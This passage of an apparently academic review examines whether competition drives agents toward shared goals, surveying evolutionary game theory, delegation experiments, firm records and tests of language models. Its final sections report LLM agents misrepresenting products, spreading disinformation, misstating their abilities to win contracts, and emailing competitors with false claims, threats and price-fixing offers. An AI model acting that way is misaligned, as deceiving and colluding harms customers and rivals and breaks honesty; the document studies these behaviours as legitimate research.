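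In larger populations, extortion can help cooperation get started. A population in which everyone always defects can stay that way for a long time. Extortioners can replace these defectors by chance because they earn the same, and players using win-stay-lose-shift can then replace the extortioners.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied "generous" zero-determinant strategies. These strategies also tie the two players' scores together, but the generous player bears more of the loss whenever the pair earns less than it would from full cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 agents each, which started with extortioners and could use only zero-determinant strategies. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity.

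A generous strategy can still be too forgiving. In a population of *N*, selection can't favour any other strategy replacing it as long as the partner loses at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) for each unit that the generous player loses. For 100 agents, this threshold is about 0.51. Milder punishment still puts a rare newcomer at a disadvantage, but the newcomer gains too much if it becomes common by chance.

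When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that depends on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. They may still have spent most of their time elsewhere, because such strategies are a tiny fraction of those possible.

Hilbe and colleagues found that large populations moved towards win-stay-lose-shift, while Stewart and Plotkin found conditions in which generous strategies beat it. The winner depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the available strategies. All these winners cooperate with each other in every round, so the populations behave alike unless an agent makes a mistake or a defector arrives. These simulations are therefore evidence that behaviour can converge, but they provide no evidence about final goals, because the agents are only lists of probabilities and have no goals.

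### Recognition and stubbornness

Extortioners could avoid hurting each other if they recognised their own kind. Adami and Hintze calculated that zero-determinant agents that carried a tag, and cooperated with anyone who had it, would take over from unconditional defectors once they made up more than 20% of the population. If their rivals also recognised and cooperated with each other, the tagged agents would need to make up over 69%. As in the models of discriminating types, which type takes over depends on how common each was at the start.

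Strategies can also learn to recognise copies of themselves without a designer planning it. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies, including some trained for the study by simulated evolution to spread or to resist newcomers. Some of the trained strategies developed a handshake, a sequence of moves that identifies them to their copies. The strategies that best resisted newcomers used handshakes, while the best invaders had been trained to maximise total payoff.

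Extortion can also last when the two players come from different populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). When hosts and symbionts evolved at similar speeds, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they adapted to whatever their hosts did, while the hosts slowly became extortioners and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

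This is some evidence against the claim that an AGI which passes up a useful rewrite soon dies. If one group of AGIs could rewrite itself much faster than another, the faster group might be the one to give in, and the two groups would end up behaving very differently. However, the slow hosts did well partly because they competed only with other hosts.

### When the reward itself evolves

A simulation of how wants evolve needs agents that learn how to act from something like a utility function. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The rule that assigns the reward is the closest thing such an agent has to a utility function, although a trained agent may not value exactly what the rule rewards.

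In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let part of this rule evolve in a population of 50 agents that played two video games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy players destroy the crop.

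Each agent received a reward for the apples it collected and an "intrinsic" reward from a small neural network. The network took the five players' recent rewards as inputs, so it could make an agent like or dislike others' success. Agents learned to act on the total reward, but selection counted only the apples, minus penalties from a beam that players could use to punish each other. In this report's terms, the apples and penalties were the material payoff, and the total reward was the utility function.

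Without the intrinsic reward, groups scored a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When each agent had its own network and met random partners, the networks tended to become selfish as they evolved, and groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. But when the experimenters grouped agents with others who had recently been about as cooperative, the totals rose sharply. This grouping made no difference to agents without intrinsic rewards. These results fit the models of hidden preferences, in which concern for others spreads when similar agents meet more often than by chance.

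Groups also did well with random partners if all five players in a game had the same reward network and that network was selected for the group's total success. The part of each agent that chose its actions still competed for individual success. The experiment shows that sharing a reward function can lead to cooperation. Because the designers made the agents share one, it doesn't show that competition would lead them to do so.

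The networks that evolved under this arrangement differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two last-layer weights ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues think it was enough there for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from picking too many apples. The first-layer weights took arbitrary positive values in both games, since there was little selection on them. So a population could solve its problem without settling on one exact reward function. The study didn't compare repeated runs of the same game, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two games.

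Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic rewards help partly because they turn distant consequences into immediate ones. An agent that is rewarded when others succeed doesn't have to work out that its greed today will ruin the orchard later. This resembles Millidge's argument that values are useful to agents that can't calculate the best action every time. It remains open whether agents with more foresight would evolve the same rewards. The agents also couldn't see each other's reward networks, so the study doesn't test whether agents treat another agent better when they can see its goals.

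### Learners that shape each other

An agent can also influence how others later behave by manipulating how they learn, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) calls shaping. Ann shapes Bob when she makes cooperation his best response.

A naive learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and treats other players as if they never changed. Two naive learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an alternative called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, explain the difference with equations. Let *a* and *b* be the strategies of the two players and *R*₁ and *R*₂ their scores. A naive first player changes *a* to increase *R*₁(*a*, *b*), while a LOLA player changes *a* to increase

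*R*₁(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*), where Δ*b* = α ∂*R*₂/∂*b*.

Here Δ*b* is the change the second player would make if it were a naive learner with step size α. The LOLA player accounts for how its own strategy affects that change. Two LOLA players were among the first learners to discover tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

However, each LOLA player wrongly assumes that the other is naive. If both firms in the duopoly were shapers (not an example from these papers), each might make 5 units, expecting the other to produce less, and neither would make a profit, as with the fixed orders. Even if each expected the other to move only a fifth of the way to its best reply, each would make 3.46 units and earn 10.7, compared with 11.1 for each of two naive learners.

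LOLA also looks only a few learning steps ahead, and in demonstrations it had access to the opponent's strategy or learning process. Lu and colleagues avoided both limitations by treating each complete game as a single move in a larger one. Their agent, M-FOS, learns which strategy to use in the next game, given how its opponent has been changing. Against naive learners, it discovered the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson had described. Two M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate, helped by a training schedule that gradually shifted their opponents from naive learners to each other. Without such a schedule, the outcome can depend heavily on where training starts.

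Changing the reward can partly replace this kind of foresight. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives otherwise naive learners an extra reward for reciprocating and gets many of the same effects as shaping. Here, too, the designers chose the extra reward, and competition had no part in selecting it.

### When everyone is a shaper

Two learning extortioners can end up cooperating, although two fixed extortioners earn the mutual-defection payoff. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their agents base their moves on a record of many games, which lets them see how others learn. These agents learn to extort naive learners. When two of these extortioners meet, each makes cooperation more rewarding for the other, and because both are still learning, both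 become more cooperative.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found the same effect without separate naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents choose each move from the full record of a 100-round game, so they can adapt during a game without changing their parameters. They played half their games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen, fixed strategies, without being told which kind they faced. In experiments run ten times each, two learning methods led to cooperation between the learners.

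Weis and colleagues tested the explanation one step at a time:

- An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and respond well to it.
- They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
- They then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then from one game to the next.

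Cooperation broke down if the learners trained only against each other. It also broke down if they knew at the start of each game whether their opponent was another learner or a simple opponent, and exactly what strategy a simple opponent used. They then had no reason to learn to adapt during a game, and an agent that doesn't adapt is harder to shape. So giving agents more information about their opponents made them less cooperative, although the information covered the opponents' types and strategies, not their final goals.

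The agents' rewards never changed in these experiments. Each agent tried to maximise its own score whether it cooperated, defected or extorted. This is evidence against the idea that selfish agents have to change their goals before they can cooperate, at least when they interact repeatedly. The experiments don't show how the agents would behave in a final round where the stakes were high enough to make betraying a partner worthwhile. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same ideas to language models.

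### What the designer decides

The settings of a simulation can determine its result. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could lead to cooperation or defection, depending on factors such as the mutation rate and how quickly agents are replaced. Adami and Hintze later started 40 runs with their zero-determinant strategy and a mutation rate of 1% per gene. On average, the strategies evolved towards a cooperative one, even though the zero-determinant strategy does slightly better against it when there are no mutations.

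Designers also choose the opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) warn that earlier conclusions often rest on a few rather arbitrarily selected strategies. They ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all the conditions tested.

A population can converge only on a utility function that the simulation allows its agents to have. The reward networks in Wang and colleagues' simulation received information only about players' rewards, so no agent could have evolved a separate desire for clean water or paperclips. Even if all the networks had become identical, they would have converged within a narrow set of utility functions.

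The strength of selection also varies widely. In Stewart and Plotkin's runs that began with extortion, an agent that compared itself with one earning 0.1 more per round copied it about 52% of the time. In the runs where Hilbe and colleagues allowed every strategy based on the previous round, an agent with the same gap copied the other more than 99.99% of the time. The second rule is much closer to an environment where falling slightly behind means death, but average payoffs still rose as populations grew, so harsh selection alone need not make agents ruin each other.

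None of these simulations includes agents that rewrite their own reward functions and show them to potential partners, as Miller and colleagues imagine. Someone could build such a simulation, but would have to decide how easily agents can fake the reward functions they show. The models of deception suggest that this decision alone could determine whether trustworthy agents survive.

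## Experiments and records on people and firms

Experiments on people and records of firms can show whether anyone adopts an objective to influence a rival, and whether the rival then reacts as the models assume. Unlike simulated agents, whose designer decides what they can want, people bring their own wants to an experiment. The records show how firms paid their managers and when the firms closed. Neither the people nor the firms live in a hyper-competitive environment.

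### Owners, managers and sales bonuses

In the duopoly theory, an owner gains by rewarding a manager for sales, because the rival's manager sees the contract and produces less. *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested this with 72 students in Berlin, half playing owners and half playing managers. Each owner kept the same manager for 15 "years".

Every year, the owners of two competing firms each chose between a contract that paid the manager for profit alone and one that added a bonus for sales. Everyone in the market saw both contracts, and the managers then chose to make 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. Production cost nothing, and the price was 60 minus total output. If managers maximise their own pay, this should happen:

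| Contracts | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| both reward profit | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| one adds a sales bonus, the other doesn't | 28 and 16 | 448 and 256 |
| both add a sales bonus | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |

The students saw slightly adjusted versions of these profits. The bonus pays better whatever the other owner does, so the theory predicts that both owners will choose it and end up poorer.

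Owners seldom chose the bonus. They chose it in 17.8% of cases when the same two firms competed throughout, and in 16.1% when firms changed rivals every year. Managers in both versions set output four times a year, which gave them time to learn. In a third version, with new rivals every year and only one output decision, owners chose the bonus in 26.7% of cases. In the second version, no owner chose it in any of the last five years.

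People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which may explain why many owners began with profit contracts. But cooperation in such experiments usually declines over time, and here it didn't. Huck and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the managers behaved. In theory, a manager paid for profit who faced a rival with a sales bonus should have cut output to 16 units, while the rival made 28. With fixed rivals, the managers paid for profit made 23 on average, and those with the bonus made 24.3.

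By the price formula, the most profitable reply to a rival's output of 24.3 units is about 18. Making 23 instead lowered the firm's own profit by about 8% and the rival's by about 29%. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers were punishing an aggressive rival because they disliked falling behind. This higher output made it more profitable for owners to avoid the bonus. An owner who offered it when the other didn't earned only 293 points, while two owners who both rewarded profit earned about 420 each, judging by their average output.

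So the commitment effect failed because the rivals were not *Homo economicus*. Showing a desire for sales helps only when rivals respond by backing down.

The result can also be read as more favorable to the 2020 hypothesis. The managers' dislike of falling behind discouraged other owners from using aggressive contracts, and so led them to treat the managers' firms better. But the managers already had this dislike when they came to the laboratory, so competition between the firms didn't create it.

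If the theory failed because human managers felt resentment, it should work better with managers who can't feel any. Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, studied a market in which a private owner wanted profit and a public owner wanted the greatest benefit for society. Both kinds of owner rewarded sales roughly as the theory predicts, but only under certain conditions, including having a robot play the manager.

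### Paying managers to beat the rival

An owner can also reward a manager for doing better than the other firm. In the earlier duopoly, the price is 12 minus total output and each unit costs 2. A manager who cares only about how much more profit the firm makes than its rival will produce 5 units whatever the rival does. If the rival's owner can use only sales contracts, the firm earns 12.5 and the rival earns 6.25.

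If both owners use such contracts, they do best to put less weight on the rival's profit. In equilibrium, each manager maximises the firm's own profit minus a third of the rival's, and each firm earns about 9.4. That is more than the 8 each earns when both use sales contracts, but less than the 11.1 each would earn if both managers maximised only their own firm's profit.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, let owners choose between the two kinds of contract. Owners chose relative performance more often, as the model predicted. Managers' output responded to the contracts in the expected direction but tended to be higher than predicted. Owners weighted the managers' two objectives more evenly than is optimal in the theory. An earlier account of this experiment, *Strategic Delegation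 in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), reported that output did not respond to the contracts and suggested fairness as the reason, so the later finding about output is somewhat uncertain.

These experiments all used quantities, which are strategic substitutes. Potters and Yang (2019) compared substitutes with complements. With substitutes, owners chose incentives that made their managers more competitive, as the theory predicts. With complements, the theory predicts that owners will make their managers more cooperative, but they didn't.

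The owners were willing to adopt an objective that makes a rival retreat, but not one that encourages a rival to treat them well. This fits poorly with the argument of Miller and colleagues, in which AGIs change their goals so that others will treat them well.

### Can people see who will cooperate?

Everyone in the delegation experiments could read the contracts, but people's preferences are harder to read. Frank's theory of honest blushing works only if those preferences are at least partly visible. He tested whether they are in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it. Each student predicted what the other two would do.

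Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two replications by others and three of their own, which together involved about 700 students. The odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The analysis excluded players who had openly said they would defect, since everyone believed them. In the experiment with the largest groups, there was no sign that students could predict each other's choices.

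With an odds ratio of 2.19, people who predict cooperation for 80% of cooperators would also predict it for about 65% of defectors. If two-thirds of people cooperate, these predictions would be right 65% of the time, compared with 58% for random guesses that predict cooperation equally often. But someone who assumed that everyone would cooperate would be right 67% of the time.

That is far too inaccurate for a secret handshake. In the earlier example, newcomers who made up 1% of the population fell behind when they mistook only 2% of defectors for their own kind. Frank's argument requires less accuracy, because cooperators who are already common may gain from being only slightly better than chance at finding each other.

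In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. About 66% of their choices in the game were cooperative, and they guessed each other's choices no better than chance. Some people who watched the conversations on video did slightly better, but they were reliably accurate only about students of the opposite sex. An earlier experiment had linked crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face to selfishness, but in this study those cues did not predict who would defect.

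Manson and colleagues point out that when people know about the game, they can discuss it and make promises, so their partners have to detect lies. This may be easier than recognising a selfish person who has nothing to lie about. If so, the successful predictions were about what people intended to do in the next few minutes, and they are weak evidence about whether others can see a lasting preference. The evidence is mixed, though, since Manson and colleagues also cite two experiments in which people predicted choices in a game nobody had announced. In one of them, only people with high general trust could do it.

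People might predict each other better if they have known each other longer, but there is little data on this. Sparks and colleagues found that the few acquaintances in one of the earlier experiments predicted each other perfectly. In an experiment Sparks and colleagues ran themselves, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

Letting people choose their partners doesn't necessarily protect cooperators either. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* reports that people who intended to defect were more popular as partners than people who intended to cooperate, so competition to be chosen may reward being charming as much as being cooperative.

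AGIs that can inspect each other's code might judge each other's dispositions much better than students who chat for half an hour. But if people can barely see each other's dispositions, human kindness probably did not spread mainly because others could see it. That would make human evolution a weaker precedent for the 2020 hypothesis than Frank's theory suggests.

### How much people's preferences differ

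According to the *Homo moralis* model, people in a stable population all give the same weight, κ, to what would happen if the other person acted as they do. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) tested how well this describes real people by having participants play social dilemmas in a laboratory and estimating their preferences from their choices.

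Preferences varied considerably, and two or three types described the participants well. All of the types had some Kantian concern, but they differed in whether they disliked being ahead of their partner, being behind, or both. In an earlier draft, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) described two types, one combining Kantian concern with a dislike of inequality and the other combining it with spite.

People with the same morality can therefore behave differently. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose two people each have a κ of 0.2 and a partner who has already cooperated. Cooperating is worth 2 to them, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. If one of them also loses 0.4 for every unit she earns above her partner, defecting is worth only 3.4 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.8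 to her, so she cooperates. If the other minds only earning less than his partner, he defects.

This looks like partial convergence, because the types share a moral component but differ in their attitudes to other people's success. It partly supports the idea that selection favours Kantian morality, but the stable type in that model would have no spite or dislike of inequality. The types are also a statistical summary of one group of participants, and another group might need a different one.

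People can behave differently for reasons other than their social preferences. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, so they had no partner to feel generous or spiteful towards. Some still never cooperated and others always did, perhaps because they differed in how patient they were or how well they understood the game. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) find that theoretical models predict well the situations in which people cooperate, but are less reliable at predicting which strategies people use when a game has no known end.

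People's preferences may vary because selection preserves a mixture, as it does with hawks and *Homo economicus*, or because selection is too weak to have eliminated the variety yet. If one type leaves 1% more descendants than another in every generation, it needs about 920 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%, or about 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. Even a 10% advantage would take about 2,400 years.

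Few social environments last long enough for one type of preference to take over. A preference that helped people hunt together may have been a disadvantage when their descendants farmed separate fields, and selection would then have changed direction before either type took over. The experiments show that ordinary competition has not given people the same utility function, but they can't show what much harsher competition would do. To tell a stable mixture of types from unfinished selection, researchers would need to know whether each type does better when it is rare, which they can't learn by measuring preferences at one moment.

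### What firms pay for and which ones survive

Selection can work much faster among firms than among people, because a firm can fail within a year. Firms can also change their managers' objectives at any time, so they resemble Miller and colleagues' AGIs more closely than people do.

Companies often compare their executives with an outside benchmark. That alone is weak evidence of a commitment effect, because an owner might use a benchmark just to avoid rewarding luck. If the price of oil doubles, every oil company's profit goes up, so comparing one company with the others better shows what its executives contributed.

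In 1999, Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick found that American executives' pay tended to rise with the performance of rival firms, and that the link was stronger in more competitive industries. Contracts designed to make managers aggressive would instead lower their pay when rivals do well. Aggarwal and Samwick explain the pattern as a way to soften competition, since a manager who gains from a rival's success has less reason to start a price war. This fits the theory for firms that compete on price. The pattern might also partly arise because boards let executives keep lucky gains from a boom in their industry, or pay them more when rivals could afford to hire them away.

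Here too, rivals may not be able to see the real contract. A published contract can influence a rival only if the rival believes the company hasn't privately agreed to different terms.

Records of which firms survive are more useful for identifying what selection acts on. Economists had often found that productive firms last longer, but they usually measured productivity by revenue, which also rises when a firm charges more. In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated productivity from price by studying American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as white bread, block ice and ready-mixed concrete. The more efficient plants tended to charge lower prices. Efficiency and strong demand both helped a plant survive, but differences in demand mattered more.

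A bakery can therefore outlast a more productive one. Suppose one baker spends $1.00 to make a loaf and sells it for $1.50. Another spends $1.20 but sells the loaf for $1.90 because her shop is next to a station. If each sells 1,000 loaves a week and pays $600 in rent, the first loses $100 a week and the second earns $100.

So selection acts on profit, which a firm can earn in several ways. A bakery can profit by influencing a rival, but also from a good location, an efficient oven or loyal customers. Even a baker who cares more about bread than money can stay in business if people pay extra for her bread.

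## Tests of language models under competition

Language models are the closest existing systems to the AGIs of the 2020 hypothesis. Researchers can adapt a model to competition either by fine-tuning it or by changing only its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes the numbers that determine all its responses. This might change what the model wants, if it wants anything, whereas a new prompt leaves the model itself unchanged.

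### Training for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, voters or social media users. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, the model wrote two messages. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning message. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

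The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new examples. They won between 50.1% and 57.5% of the contests, depending on the model, task and method. El and Zou also had GPT-4o check the messages for deceptive or harmful content. With text feedback, the share of messages that it flagged changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
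|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% and 1.3% | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% and 29.9% | 23.0% and 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% and 7.2% | 5.1% and 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.6% and 1.9% | 1.0% and 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% and 4.8% | 7.8% and 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. The 14% rise is also small, from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Three runs of the same check on the untrained model flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches, so this rise could easily be noise. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing.

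El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again won more contests after training, and misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers. Independent replications are hard to find.

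Some of the deception may come from fine-tuning itself. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but that training on the same amount of text from Reddit caused a similar decline. El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones. Adding a group trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from training on winning messages.

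Competition also didn't consistently make the two models more alike. With text feedback, the gap between their rates of social media disinformation shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 0.7, because Qwen's rate rose and Llama's fell. But the gap in populism grew from 3.7 points to 4.9.

The simulated audience judged only the messages, so a false claim could win if it sounded good. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise made-up claims because they have other sources of information. The experiment is therefore closer to the models with hidden preferences than to a market in which agents can prove their honesty.

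A model can also mislead customers without any change in its training. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to promote sponsored books made outright false claims about them 3 percentage points more often than about other books. Models that merely placed sponsored books in the conversation described both kinds in nearly the same way. The false claims may therefore result from the instructions and not from any preference of the model's own for selling sponsored books.

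### Evolving instructions

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and let its system prompt evolve. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote and didn't fine mistakes.

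When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could plan how to survive.

Selection pressure was strong at first. An agent needed 80% accuracy to break even in the first market, but the original agents averaged 37%. At that accuracy, an agent would lose 215 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. Breaking even in the second market required using no more than 100 tokens, but the original agents used about 309.

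Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, with 25 rounds per run. They also ran a version without selection, in which two randomly chosen agents disappeared every round.

| | Fines for mistakes | Charges for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% and 94% | 37% and 10% | 38% and 67% |
| Tokens per problem, first and last round | 312 and 443 | 309 and 160 | 310 and 383 |
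| Original agents with surviving descendants | 5.1 of 20 | 1.3 of 20 | 6.7 of 20 |

Prompts came to include phrases such as "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "Silence is mandatory" in the second. Accuracy also seemed to rise without selection, although ten runs were too few to be sure. If it did, that would mean the model tends to add careful instructions when it rewords a prompt, and that part of the rise to 94% would have happened without selection.

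Agents from about five different lines of descent in the first market ended up similarly accurate, and separate runs of each market moved in the same direction. These results are better evidence of convergence than the similarity among the second market's final agents. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from one original agent, so they could be alike simply because they inherited the same instructions. Even the better evidence is limited, because every line began with a variation on one prompt and used the same model.

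Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved in opposite ways in the two markets, although its parameters never changed. If it has final goals, the experiment gives no evidence that competition altered them.

Accuracy fell in the second market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. It fell because the agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and accuracy was strongly correlated with token use (0.82) across all the agents. Selection for trustworthiness could similarly change other traits in AGIs, even if they all became trustworthy, and which traits changed would depend on how the AGIs worked.

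Different models can change in different directions under the same selection rule. As Pilgrim and colleagues recount, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a repeated game about giving to others for ten generations, with the best half surviving each time. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those based on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase among those based on Gemini 1.5. The study had no version without selection, so it is unclear whether selection or the models' own tendencies when writing new strategies caused the changes.

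The experimenters' choices matter in tournaments too. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. It then let the more successful strategies spread, so any attitude that spread had to be one of those three. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran seven tournaments that mixed models from three companies with classic strategies. In one of them, the experimenters kept adding a player that moved at random so that the population wouldn't settle.

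### Competing for contracts and customers

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents compete for contracts and rewrite their own system instructions after reflecting on their performance. Of the agents discussed here, they are the most similar to AGIs that modify themselves. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents developed ways of misrepresenting their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

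Before any rewriting, the agents' deception rate was already above 84%, even when their instructions didn't mention deception, which left little room for it to rise. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help the agents win more often, so more lying isn't always an advantage. The agents changed themselves in order to influence others, as Miller and colleagues predict. But they gained by giving a false impression of their abilities, and a client who could see their new instructions would have had good reason to reject them.

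Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied competition without training or selection. Their simulation usually had four agents, which ran vending machines at the same location for a year and competed for the same customers. The agents could email and trade with each other. Their instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention deception or collusion.

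Across 20 runs with 13 models, the agents sent each other 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. In one of these emails, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 signed as Charlie Downs and invited a competitor to join a group that would keep prices high.

Competing in the same market didn't make the models behave alike. The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another, although some models sent too few emails to be ranked reliably. Models from the same developer differed from each other much more than the developers' averages differed from one another. Developers presumably reuse much of their data and methods between versions, so shared training doesn't guarantee similar conduct either.

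Agents responded to how others treated them. The odds that an agent's next email to a competitor would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high if that competitor had recently sent it a misaligned email. Misaligned emails also became rarer, and at the estimated rate their odds at the end of the year were about a quarter of what they had been at the start. Both findings show that an agent's conduct can change during a competition while its model stays the same.

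Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Emails with false claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, but the main classifier found no confirmed intent to deceive in 131 of them for which a summary of the agent's reasoning was available, though the summaries may leave intentions out. Whatever their intent, the agents often broke promises. When they promised in an ordinary email to transfer money or goods, they did so only 31.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for promises in misaligned emails.

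Competition might also weaken arrangements that keep agents honest. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared markets that relied only on sellers' reputations with markets that also used warrants. Warrants reduced deception to almost nothing when sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts, but in a price war deception returned to about the level of the markets without warrants. The price war is the most relevant of these three pressures to AGIs under hyper-competition because it is the only one that comes from competitors.

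### Do larger models want the same things?

Models might come to share values without any of these contests. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences of larger models resemble each other more than those of smaller ones. They asked 23 models to choose between many pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot", and estimated each model's utility function from its choices.

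The method allows for inconsistent answers. It gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and assumes that the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. The largest models were very consistent. Fewer than 1% of their sampled preferences formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

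Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' lists of utilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities.

Some of this trend could come from measurement noise. Smaller models answer less consistently, so their estimated utilities are less accurate. If two models had identical values but noise accounted for half of the variation in each model's estimated utilities, their measured similarity would be only about 0.5. If noise accounted for a tenth, it would be about 0.9. Measured similarity could therefore rise with size even if the underlying values were equally alike at every size.

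The larger models' shared preferences also don't look much like a utility function optimised for survival. The more capable the model, the lower it ranked outcomes that gave AIs coercive power. Most of the models had similar political views, generally left-leaning. They had only a moderate preference for outcomes in which AIs like themselves spread.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models resemble each other because they learned from overlapping text. This is more plausible than hyper-competition as an explanation, since the models hadn't competed with each other for survival. Competition between developers could still have contributed if they all trained their models to satisfy similar customers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train some models on different texts and put them through the same competition, and train others on the same text without competition.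 El and Zou's experiment is a small step towards this, since Qwen and Llama come from different companies, but its results on similarity were mixed.

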